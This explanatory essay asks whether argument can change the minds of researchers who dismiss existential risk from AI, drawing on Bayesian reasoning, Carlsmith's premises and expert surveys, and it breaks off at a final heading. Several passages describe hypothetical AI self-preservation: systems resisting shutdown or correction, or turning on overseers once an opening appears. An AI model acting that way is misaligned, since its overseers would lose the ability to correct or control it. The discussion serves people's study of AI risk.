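# Can argument change the minds of people who dismiss existential risk from AI?

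## Who dismisses existential risk, and what counts as changing a mind

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation from which survivors never recover. Several leading figures in artificial intelligence (AI) believe that the technology poses such a risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said that year that the world needs an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Other researchers of similar standing think the idea of existential risk from AI is mistaken or not worth their time. Whether argument can change their minds depends on why they hold that view and on what counts as changing them.

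Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential" only for extinction. The definition matters in an argument because someone who says that AI will not kill everybody has not yet addressed whether humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

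### The argument for the risk

The argument is roughly that people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, since goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that training may also produce such behaviour where nobody intends it. It is hard to specify exactly what people want, so a system's goal may differ from what its makers intended, much as King Midas's wish for gold differed from what would have made him happy. Instrumental convergence then makes the mismatch dangerous. This is the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. Whatever a system's goal, it cannot pursue it once someone has switched it off, so it would have a reason to resist correction. If it also far exceeded human beings at planning, persuasion and technical work,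 perhaps because it had repeatedly improved its own design, people might be unable to stop it.

The conclusion depends on every one of those steps, and a person can doubt any of them. A second route to disaster, in which people use AI to make pathogens or other weapons, does not require a system with goals of its own. A person can reject one route and accept the other. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans would not notice a murderous AI and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, but mainly because of malicious use.

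### Dismissers and sceptics

A dismisser does not treat existential risk from AI as a question worth serious attention, while a sceptic has considered the arguments and still gives the risk a low probability. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, talks like a dismisser. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he has "zero concerns" and called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded". By contrast, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, written by an AI researcher, calls the risk "absolutely real, but also far enough into the future" that work on both capabilities and safety should continue. It also describes AI progress and its risks as among the most important things for humanity to figure out.

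Both men and women of LeCun's view and sceptics of this kind might write down the same number for the next ten years. What separates them is whether a new argument or a new result has anywhere to land. A sceptic can usually name a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their view on the main dispute. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised four conversations that the research group AI Impacts held with researchers who expected the problem to be solved more or less by default, himself among them. He put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra effort from people who prioritise the long-run future, at around 90%. His crux was the pace of progress: supposing a sudden jump in capability, he put the chance of doom at 70%, with much less confidence in that figure. Paul Christiano, another of the four, expected to change his mind mainly through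 evidence from stronger systems, for instance a system that behaved well until it saw an opening and then turned on its overseers without catastrophic results. The conversations predate today's language models, so the figures say little about what these people think now. (A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is also "low" only beside the estimates of the most pessimistic researchers.)

The two labels describe how someone treats the question, and one person can fit both. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has called the loss-of-control claim "very unlikely and speculative" because, she argues, a superintelligent system would care about human values. In the same interview, she said that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from things that matter now. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects a specific warning, from a former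 OpenAI and Anthropic employee, that humanity might not be here in five years, and also calls such scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies".

Research on doubters often mixes the two groups. The interview invitation for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* asked for people who thought the risk "small or negligible" and the concerns overblown. That would include both sceptics who had worked out an estimate and people who had barely thought about the question. Only surveys can show how common outright dismissal is among researchers.

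### The common grounds for dismissal

Swoboda and colleagues collected objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews, wrote each out as numbered premises, and asked whether the premises hold. They rejected the objections in an analysis published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

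People can make the distraction argument without denying the risk. Its proponents say that legislators have limited time and that harms such as biased decisions, lost privacy and misinformation already have victims. They say talk of distant catastrophe increases investment in AI and lets technology executives set the terms of regulation while other people have less say. Swoboda and colleagues divide this argument into four effects and ask whether each one exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics, measured by search trends and funding, held steady or grew.

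This evidence counts against the claim that attention to present harms fell. But a careful proponent claims that those harms would otherwise have received more attention, and the evidence cannot show this either way. Swoboda and colleagues themselves allow for some trade-off, since removing bias from training data, for example, might not reduce existential risk.

The argument from human frailty holds that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, poor foresight, malice and weak regulation. There are good reasons to work on those failings anyway, and if we do, the argument goes, there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios of machine takeover. The argument is attractive because the work it recommends is useful whoever turns out to be right about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply with a dilemma. Some dangers might arise without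 any obvious failing, as when separate research groups each act sensibly but their results combine badly. If proponents answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty, then every technological harm comes from frailty, and the premise is true but gives no practical guidance. To work out which failings to fix, they may have to study takeover scenarios after all.

The third objection, that there are checkpoints at which people could stop, bears directly on the probability of catastrophe. Steven Pinker's response to the idea of a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one." Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres until somebody had automated the whole economy, and that people could stop at any point along the way.

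Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists would work, because it could earn money, hack into weapons systems, persuade people and copy itself before anyone switched it off. That reply depends heavily on defining superintelligence as something far better than humans at nearly everything. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers in Shah's summary, was not convinced that anyone would build a system able to fight all of humanity when it started with no resources or legal protections. The earlier checkpoint, not building a superintelligence, requires people to recognise a dangerous system in time and then cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new abilities have appeared unpredictably and that no frontier laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Shah was more hopeful, arguing that nobody wants a misaligned system and that racing gains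 each competitor a little power while raising the risk of extinction for everyone.

Technical researchers also have objections to the argument's premises, which this analysis leaves out. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to advance in small steps over centuries, as most fields do, because he thought intelligence was a large collection of modest tools. Shah doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a model of the world, and thought the systems of the time looked more like bundles of heuristics.

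What could change a person's mind depends on why they dismiss existential risk. Someone who holds the distraction argument can accept a 10% risk and still object to discussing it, so another demonstration of dangerous behaviour wouldn't address their objection, though evidence about budgets and legislative agendas might. Such a demonstration might move Hanson, but evidence about budgets and agendas wouldn't address his objection.

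### Three outcomes

Suppose an engineer at an AI company hears a talk arguing that AI poses an existential risk. She might raise her credence, the probability she gives to that claim, from 1% to 5% and never think about it again. She might stay at 1% but start reading the arguments because she has decided they deserve an answer. Or she might move to the company's safety team because the work is interesting and the manager is good, without changing her opinions. In each case, whether the talk "worked" depends on what counts as success.

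Real cases are less clear-cut, but they also show that people's beliefs about the risk can differ from what they support or do. Gleave found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing but still argued for safety work, because some organisations were trying very hard to build a transformative technology and the field was not doing the science and engineering to make it reliable. Hanson discussed the arguments at length, thought that perhaps a hundred people should work on the problem, and opposed spending much more on it at the time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that nearly all the leading AI chief executives have admitted an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they say "I wish I could stop". Their companies have carried on. Russell's account is second-hand, but if it is right, some of the most influential people in the field already accept the risk and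 have not acted on that belief in the way one might expect.

People who persuade others for a living know about the gap. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers, describes stages that run from awareness through conviction and engagement to championing safety at some personal sacrifice. By the author's count, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three have reached the last stage. This sequence assumes that conviction comes before engagement, but Gleave's case suggests that it need not.

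### Why change is hard to measure

Asking people whether an argument changed their mind is a poor way to find out. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) opens with a poll from Alabama's 2017 Senate race, in which 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Few of them can have meant this literally. They were saying that they supported him anyway. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution, in which people who are asked whether their opinion changed instead report what it is.

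The quantity of interest is

τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),

where Yᵢ(1) is person i's attitude after hearing the argument and Yᵢ(0) is the attitude the same person would have had without it. Nobody can observe both. When people try to reconstruct the missing one, they tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were, and they can err in either direction. A dismisser who answers "no, that didn't change my mind" may only mean "I still think it's nonsense", even if the talk moved him a little.

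Graham and Coppock suggest asking people for their present attitude first, and then for the attitude they think they would have held without the information. In a test reported in SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of respondents said that a new coronavirus variant had made them more concerned when asked directly, against 17% in the two-step version. Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2023), in *Are Trump's Indictments Rallying His Base?*, also found that direct questions drew partisan answers and implausibly large effects. The two-step version reduces the error but doesn't remove it, since people still have to guess what they would have thought without the information.

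People may remember their own opinions less well than this suggests. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered participants' survey answers and asked them to check the record. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. Their attitudes then shifted, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger among those who had also given reasons for the answers. Asking a researcher to explain a position in an interview may therefore change it slightly, or harden it.

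Random assignment avoids the problem of memory because the experimenter compares the average answers of people who heard the argument with those of people who didn't. It doesn't by itself prevent demand effects, which are changes in an answer that occur because respondents say what they think the questioner wants. A researcher talking to somebody from a safety organisation can easily concede a point out of politeness. Visible intent to persuade can also put people off. A visitor to a persuasion website, commenting on *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, wrote that sensing its purpose had made him wary before he began. So it isn't safe to assume that the bias always makes persuasion look more effective. Of the three outcomes, willingness to take the question seriously is probably the most exposed to bias, because it is easy to say "I should read more about this". Actions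 are harder to fake, but a change of job has many causes and may come years after the conversation that prompted it.

### Three answers to the question

People who have tried to persuade dismissers, or have given up trying, tend to give one of three answers. The first is that good arguments work if people hear them more than once. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written by the head of a think tank, estimates that most of the world's most influential policymakers have never had a single serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The second is that only events and demonstrations work. Russell thinks this is true of world leaders, who he says would need a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* gives milder support, reporting an impression that the alarming behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot led some sceptics to take the danger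 more seriously. The third is that dismissers are the wrong audience. According to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), nearly all the machine-learning researchers who care have made up their minds, and the effort should go to the general public, though one reader replied that researchers revise their views on these questions all the time.

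## When an argument should change a mind, in theory

Someone can hear a good argument for existential risk from AI and reasonably keep roughly the same opinion. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how much evidence should change a person's opinion, the right change is sometimes very small.

### How far one argument should move someone

In its odds form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

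The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are a person's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are their odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

An engineer who gives existential risk from AI a credence of 0.1% puts the odds at 1 to 999. To reach 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of (1/4) ÷ (1/999), which means evidence about 250 times more probable if the risk is real than if it isn't.

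The size of a change in percentage points is a poor guide to how much evidence it requires. Equal evidence produces equal shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Moving from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 10, while moving from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. A dismisser who makes the first move has therefore responded to much more evidence than someone who makes the second, even though the change would barely show up in a survey.

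Meeting a convincing argument for a disaster is evidence that the disaster is coming, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people meet convincing arguments for disasters that aren't. Suppose the engineer thinks she would meet one with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.6 if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, so hearing the argument raises her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 0.15%. If she thought convincing arguments for false disasters were rare, and put the second figure at 0.05, the ratio would be 18 and her estimate would rise to about 1.8%. So two people can agree that an argument is impressive and still disagree about how much it should change their minds, because they remember different numbers of impressive arguments that turned out to be wrong.

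She would need about 14 independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, to reach 20%. Hearing the same argument 14 times wouldn't have the same effect, because once she knows people are making it, she should expect to hear it again whether or not it is true. This counts against the view that dismissers only need to hear good arguments more often, though repetition could still help if she had misunderstood a step.

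Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes the limiting case, in which an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is true. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted one another. Since false arguments in this field sounded as good to him as true ones, the likelihood ratio was 1, and he decided to keep his prior and trust the professors. Alexander thinks most people are right to do this most of the time, since otherwise any fluent salesman or politician could talk them into anything.

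He applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he grants that only people without this defence can discover that something basic is wrong. When he describes refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right, he goes further than Bayes' rule allows, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a credence of 0.1% unchanged rather than reducing it to zero.

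Ignoring the argument is harder to defend when the listener can check its steps. A machine-learning engineer can check claims about whether training tends to produce systems that pursue goals, though she may be in Alexander's position on whether governments would shut such systems down. The stakes also matter, since a 0.15% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 12 million expected deaths, which seems enough to justify an afternoon's reading. The usual objection is that anyone could justify asking for an afternoon by imagining a large enough disaster. Alexander lists this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, among the arguments that clever people can't refute but don't act on. The objection is weaker at a probability of 0.15% than at one in a trillion, and weaker still if few rival claims reach 0.15%.

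### Arguments with many steps

The case for existential risk from AI has several steps, and small disagreements about each one compound. If an argument has six steps, someone who gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 26%, while someone who gives each 0.5 should give it about 1.6%. Their conclusions differ by a factor of nearly 17, even though they might not find each other's estimates for any single step outrageous.

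In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely it is that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He assigned a probability to each step of the argument.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith's credence |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks, make plans and understand what gaining power would bring them | 65% |
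| There will be strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

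Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers not to rely heavily on these numbers, because his central estimate had moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%. Raising only the first five premises by ten percentage points each gives about 12%, and lowering them by the same amount gives about 1.8%.

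The table also helps to explain why impressive new systems don't persuade everyone. Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT, but a reader who now treats his first premise as certain and keeps his other figures still gets an overall probability of only about 8%. Most of Carlsmith's remaining doubt concerned what people would do. He expected testing to reveal many problems before deployment, thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, and thought damage on that scale was still very far from the disempowerment of everyone. A sceptic with those doubts can watch AI improve for years and hardly change their estimate of the risk.

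This kind of multiplication is itself disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about the risk, calls misuse of the method the multiple-stage fallacy, and Kaufman (2016) quotes his objections at length in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky argues that people have to estimate each step as if all the earlier ones had already happened, but rarely change their picture of the world enough when they only imagine this. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. By the time Trump had passed several of them, Silver's original picture of the race needed replacing, and his estimates of the later stages should have allowed for that. Yudkowsky adds that people forget there may be other routes to the same outcome. He also objects that because people avoid giving steps extreme probabilities, a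 motivated sceptic can push the probability of any conclusion towards zero by listing more steps.

Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that freezing a body leads to later revival as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones, knew of no likely alternative route, and had wanted the answer to come out high. He accepted that imagining surprising steps is hard, but argued that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who pass each stage, and do much better that way than by guessing the total. He added that two failures are too few to show whether the method generally helps or hurts.

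Carlsmith anticipated most of this. He conceded that catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding, which makes his product strictly a lower bound. He also redid the calculation with three premises and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, since he already knew the answer from the longer version, and he said himself that the exercise did little to remove possible biases. He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how many things must be true for an argument's conclusion to hold. A worried person can make the opposite mistake by listing many overlapping routes to disaster and adding up their probabilities.

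Some people distrust long theoretical arguments about the future, however plausible each step looks. Forecasters with good short-term records tend to share this distrust, and Carlsmith feels some of it himself. His scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are generally wrong, often in ways their authors never discussed. Better support for the fourth premise would do little to persuade someone with that worry. A successful prediction might, if the theory implied it in advance and its critics had expected a different result.

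### Why disagreement persists

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot agree to disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Under these conditions their credences must be equal, even if they have different evidence and never share it.

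To prove this, let E be everything that is common knowledge between them, and let A be the claim. The first person may have any of several bodies of private evidence compatible with E, and each would give her a credence of q₁ in A. Her credence given E alone is an average of these credences, so it is also q₁. By the same reasoning, the second person's credence given E alone is q₂. Because they share a prior, they must give A the same probability given E, so q₁ = q₂.

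Disputes about AI don't meet these conditions. The engineer and a worried colleague probably didn't start with the same expectations about how technologies develop or how often predictions of doom come true. Their credences are rarely common knowledge either, since one of them may be exaggerating for effect or being polite. Carlsmith's estimate moved tenfold with his mood, which suggests that many people have no settled number to share. Each must also believe that the other reasons well, and many people on both sides of this debate don't believe that about their opponents.

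Aumann's result is still a reason not to ignore a thoughtful opponent. If the engineer believes her colleague is as careful and well informed as she is, his estimate of 20% is evidence about what he has seen, and her 0.1% likewise gives him evidence about what she has seen. The theorem doesn't show which of them should change their estimate more.

A whole field's opinion is evidence in the same way. Suppose the probability that AI researchers would mostly ignore existential risk is 0.9 if the risk is not real and 0.5 if it is. They might ignore a real risk because they are busy, their employers want products and few of them study the question. Their indifference then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and should lower an outsider's probability that the risk is real from 10% to about 6%.

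That effect is modest, and adding more researchers doesn't enlarge it much. If ten researchers had each investigated independently, and each one's indifference counted two to one against the risk, together they would count about a thousand to one. But researchers in one field read the same papers and take cues from one another, so ten of them may count for little more than one or two. Many also may not have examined the argument. Alexander could defer to historians because people had read Velikovsky and answered him. A sceptic who has worked through the case for AI risk likewise gives an outsider a reason to doubt it, but a dismisser who has never read it mainly provides evidence about what the field finds interesting. Anyone who counts indifference against the risk also has to count the alarm of Geoffrey Hinton and others in its favour. Carlsmith noted a selection problem on the worried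 side too, since the people he discusses these questions with most are heavily selected for being concerned about them.

### Motives and the setting of an argument

So far the engineer has been trying to get the right answer. Ziva Kunda, a psychologist, argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people often reason towards a conclusion they want to reach. This motive affects which memories they search for and what standard of proof they apply. In one of her experiments, people read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, but coffee drinking made no such difference among men.

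A researcher whose salary and life's work depend on building AI has a similar motive to dismiss the danger, just as someone whose job and friendships depend on the danger being real has a motive to believe in it. But Kunda also held that people can't believe whatever they please, because they need a justification that would look reasonable to a neutral observer. Her account therefore implies that clear evidence should work better than a chain of debatable steps, which gives a motivated listener plenty of places to object. It also implies that privacy should help a little, because a researcher can then concede a point without losing face, though his salary and his pride in his work still give him reasons to resist.

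Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed a different explanation in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). According to their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. This would explain why people are lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments but more discerning when they assess someone else's. Mercier and Sperber cite a logic puzzle with cards that most people fail alone but groups solve far more often when they discuss it.

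The two accounts differ most about solitary thought. For Mercier and Sperber, a dismisser who reads an essay alone is poorly placed to judge it, because nobody answers his objections and he has little reason to test them. Talking to someone who disagrees should work better, provided both want the right answer. In a public debate each speaker is trying to win, so the theory gives little reason to expect either to change his mind, but an onlooker may judge the argument quite well. Kunda's account gives no special reason to avoid reading alone, and a dismisser who does so at least has nobody to impress.

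Neither theory settles how people respond to arguments about AI risk. The correct solution to the card puzzle is easy to recognise once explained, but a forecast about technology that nobody has built can't be checked that way. Experiments on evidence and rapport in other subjects are a closer guide.

### What the two sides disagree about

If the dispute came down to values, more evidence would do little to resolve it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for its source in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's case into premises and label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by different speakers, and in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs the conclusions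 contradicted each other. For these pairs, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots of disagreement, compared with the 28.6% expected if speakers had disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. Forecasts made up 25.7%, against an expected 10.7%. Current facts (19.0%) and values (11.1%) both made up a smaller share than expected. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement over moral values, which is a little stronger than the newer figures support.

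Koçak and colleagues describe the causal dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, and some add that a designed system lacks the drives evolution gave animals. Pessimists see it as a process that produces abilities and failures its makers do not foresee. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one.

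The method has limits. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection depended on at least one unstated premise that the models filled in, and speakers left values unstated more often than any other type of premise. The researchers checked the extracted arguments against human coding for only thirty speakers. They also studied what guests said in public, which may differ from what persuaded those guests. People who use the distraction argument are probably under-represented, since they object to discussing existential risk at all.

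Even so, the finding helps explain why one piece of evidence can move some people but not others. If an AI model resists shutdown in a laboratory test, someone who thinks that goals emerge unpredictably in training might judge this six times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. Someone who thinks of AI as a designed product sees an ordinary bug, about equally likely either way. Both can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same test and end up further apart than they began. Showing the second person more tests of the same kind won't help much until the two have argued about what would distinguish a bug from an emerging goal.

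## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys of AI researchers also show the division between people who see AI as a designed product and people who expect it to develop aims of its own. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts which objections they accepted and how much of the safety literature they knew. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded, about 10%. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

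### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections from 42 interviews with AI experts. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
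|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
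| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These answers make it hard to count how many participants dismiss the risk outright. The first statement comes closest to outright dismissal, and 42% agreed with it. But 77% agreed with the last one, so at least 19% agreed with both. Those participants may have been thinking of disasters that don't require AGI. One participant wrote that the pressing danger was evil corporations using AI unethically, not evil AI.

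Answers tended to fall into two clusters. In one, which Field calls the view of AI as a controllable tool, people expected future AIs to be tools without goals, thought that others overstate the risks, and believed that turning a system off will always be possible. In the other, which he calls the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent, people expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Views about control also varied with how soon participants wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8.

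Researchers aren't necessarily divided into two camps just because the statements form two clusters. Field picked the five statements with the strongest correlations, and the academics' averages on four of them are close to the midpoint of 3. The same correlations would appear if researchers' views were spread along a continuum, with many in the middle who might move toward either end. But the pattern is probably more than an accident of a small sample, because it resembles the dispute over design and emergence that Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests.

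The differences between professions are less reliable. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had only seven people. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14.

### What reading a passage did

Field had participants rate the statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and then rate the statements again. In one passage, Stuart Russell explains why an advanced system might not do what its makers want. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about technologies other than AI. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a *WIRED* news article about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

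Afterwards, participants agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. Neither shift was statistically significant, and the passages had similar effects. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One reader complained about a passage, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to extending trends on a graph into the future.

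The experiment had too few participants to support Field's interpretation of the small shifts as evidence that experts have robust, coherent worldviews. Only 87 people continued past the passage they were shown, about 22 for each of the four passages.

By a rough calculation, Field could have missed a real effect. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 1.19 points. If each person's two ratings, given minutes apart, had a correlation of 0.8, Field would have needed a true difference of about 0.6 points between one passage and the news article to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is equivalent to three readers in five each moving one step towards concern. Pooling the three warnings against the news article would have lowered the threshold only to about half a point. If the warnings had moved one reader in five by one step,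 he would have had only about a 20% chance of finding a significant result.

The experiment is evidence against large effects from a few minutes' reading, but it provides little evidence about small ones. Its design may also have hidden some persuasion, because people who have just committed themselves to an answer may repeat it for consistency, and an article about malicious uses of AI could have raised concern in the baseline group too. But participants could easily guess the purpose of the second set of questions, so a demand effect could have produced the small shifts that Field did see. He didn't follow participants up, and the 24 people who had already dropped out may have been those with the least patience for the subject.

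### Unfamiliarity as an explanation

The least concerned participants tended to be the least familiar with the safety literature. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises. If he is right, someone who wants to persuade people who dismiss the risk should start by explaining the basic concepts.

The survey's most quotable figure exaggerates how unfamiliar the experts were with instrumental convergence. According to the abstract, only 21% "had heard of" the concept, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it. The remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had heard only the name, so more than 37% had heard of it.

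People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the participants expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but only 37% knew even a little about the term. Similarly, 43% had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest errors on its training data, though many of them presumably do this in their work.

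The statistical link between familiarity and concern is weak, although Field calls it strong in the paper's conclusion. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in familiarity are associated with only about 5% of the variation in that belief. With 111 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40.

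Safety researchers may account for much of this correlation. They know the vocabulary through their work, and nearly all of them reject the claim that the risks are overblown. If they made up 8% of the sample and scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17, given a realistic spread of answers. This would be true even if familiarity made no difference among other researchers.

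Field also compared participants by their knowledge of scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, against 41% of the rest. That 15% is roughly four people out of 26. If the seven safety researchers were all among the 26, their average score of 1.29 means that none of them can have agreed. Without them, the figure would be four out of 19, or 21%. The gap between 21% and 41% is still sizeable, but with so few people it could be due to chance.

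Any remaining link between familiarity and concern could run in either direction. A researcher who becomes worried about AI has a reason to read about it, and the Cambridge fellows had applied to a programme on the subject. Someone who glances at the argument and finds it silly will probably stop reading, and so score low on familiarity.

Many researchers also have doubts based on what they know. Academics in Field's sample mostly rejected the claim that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, a question within their own field. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), half the respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates technological progress, no more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct. The questionnaire also included an excerpt from Russell's argument. Teaching these people the vocabulary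 of AI safety would not change their objections.

Unfamiliarity probably explains some dismissal, because people can't weigh an argument they haven't heard. Field's reading experiment is a better test of how much it explains than his correlations are, because he randomly assigned what participants read. A short explanation had no clear benefit in that experiment, though a longer course of reading might do more.

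### Dates and risk estimates since 2016

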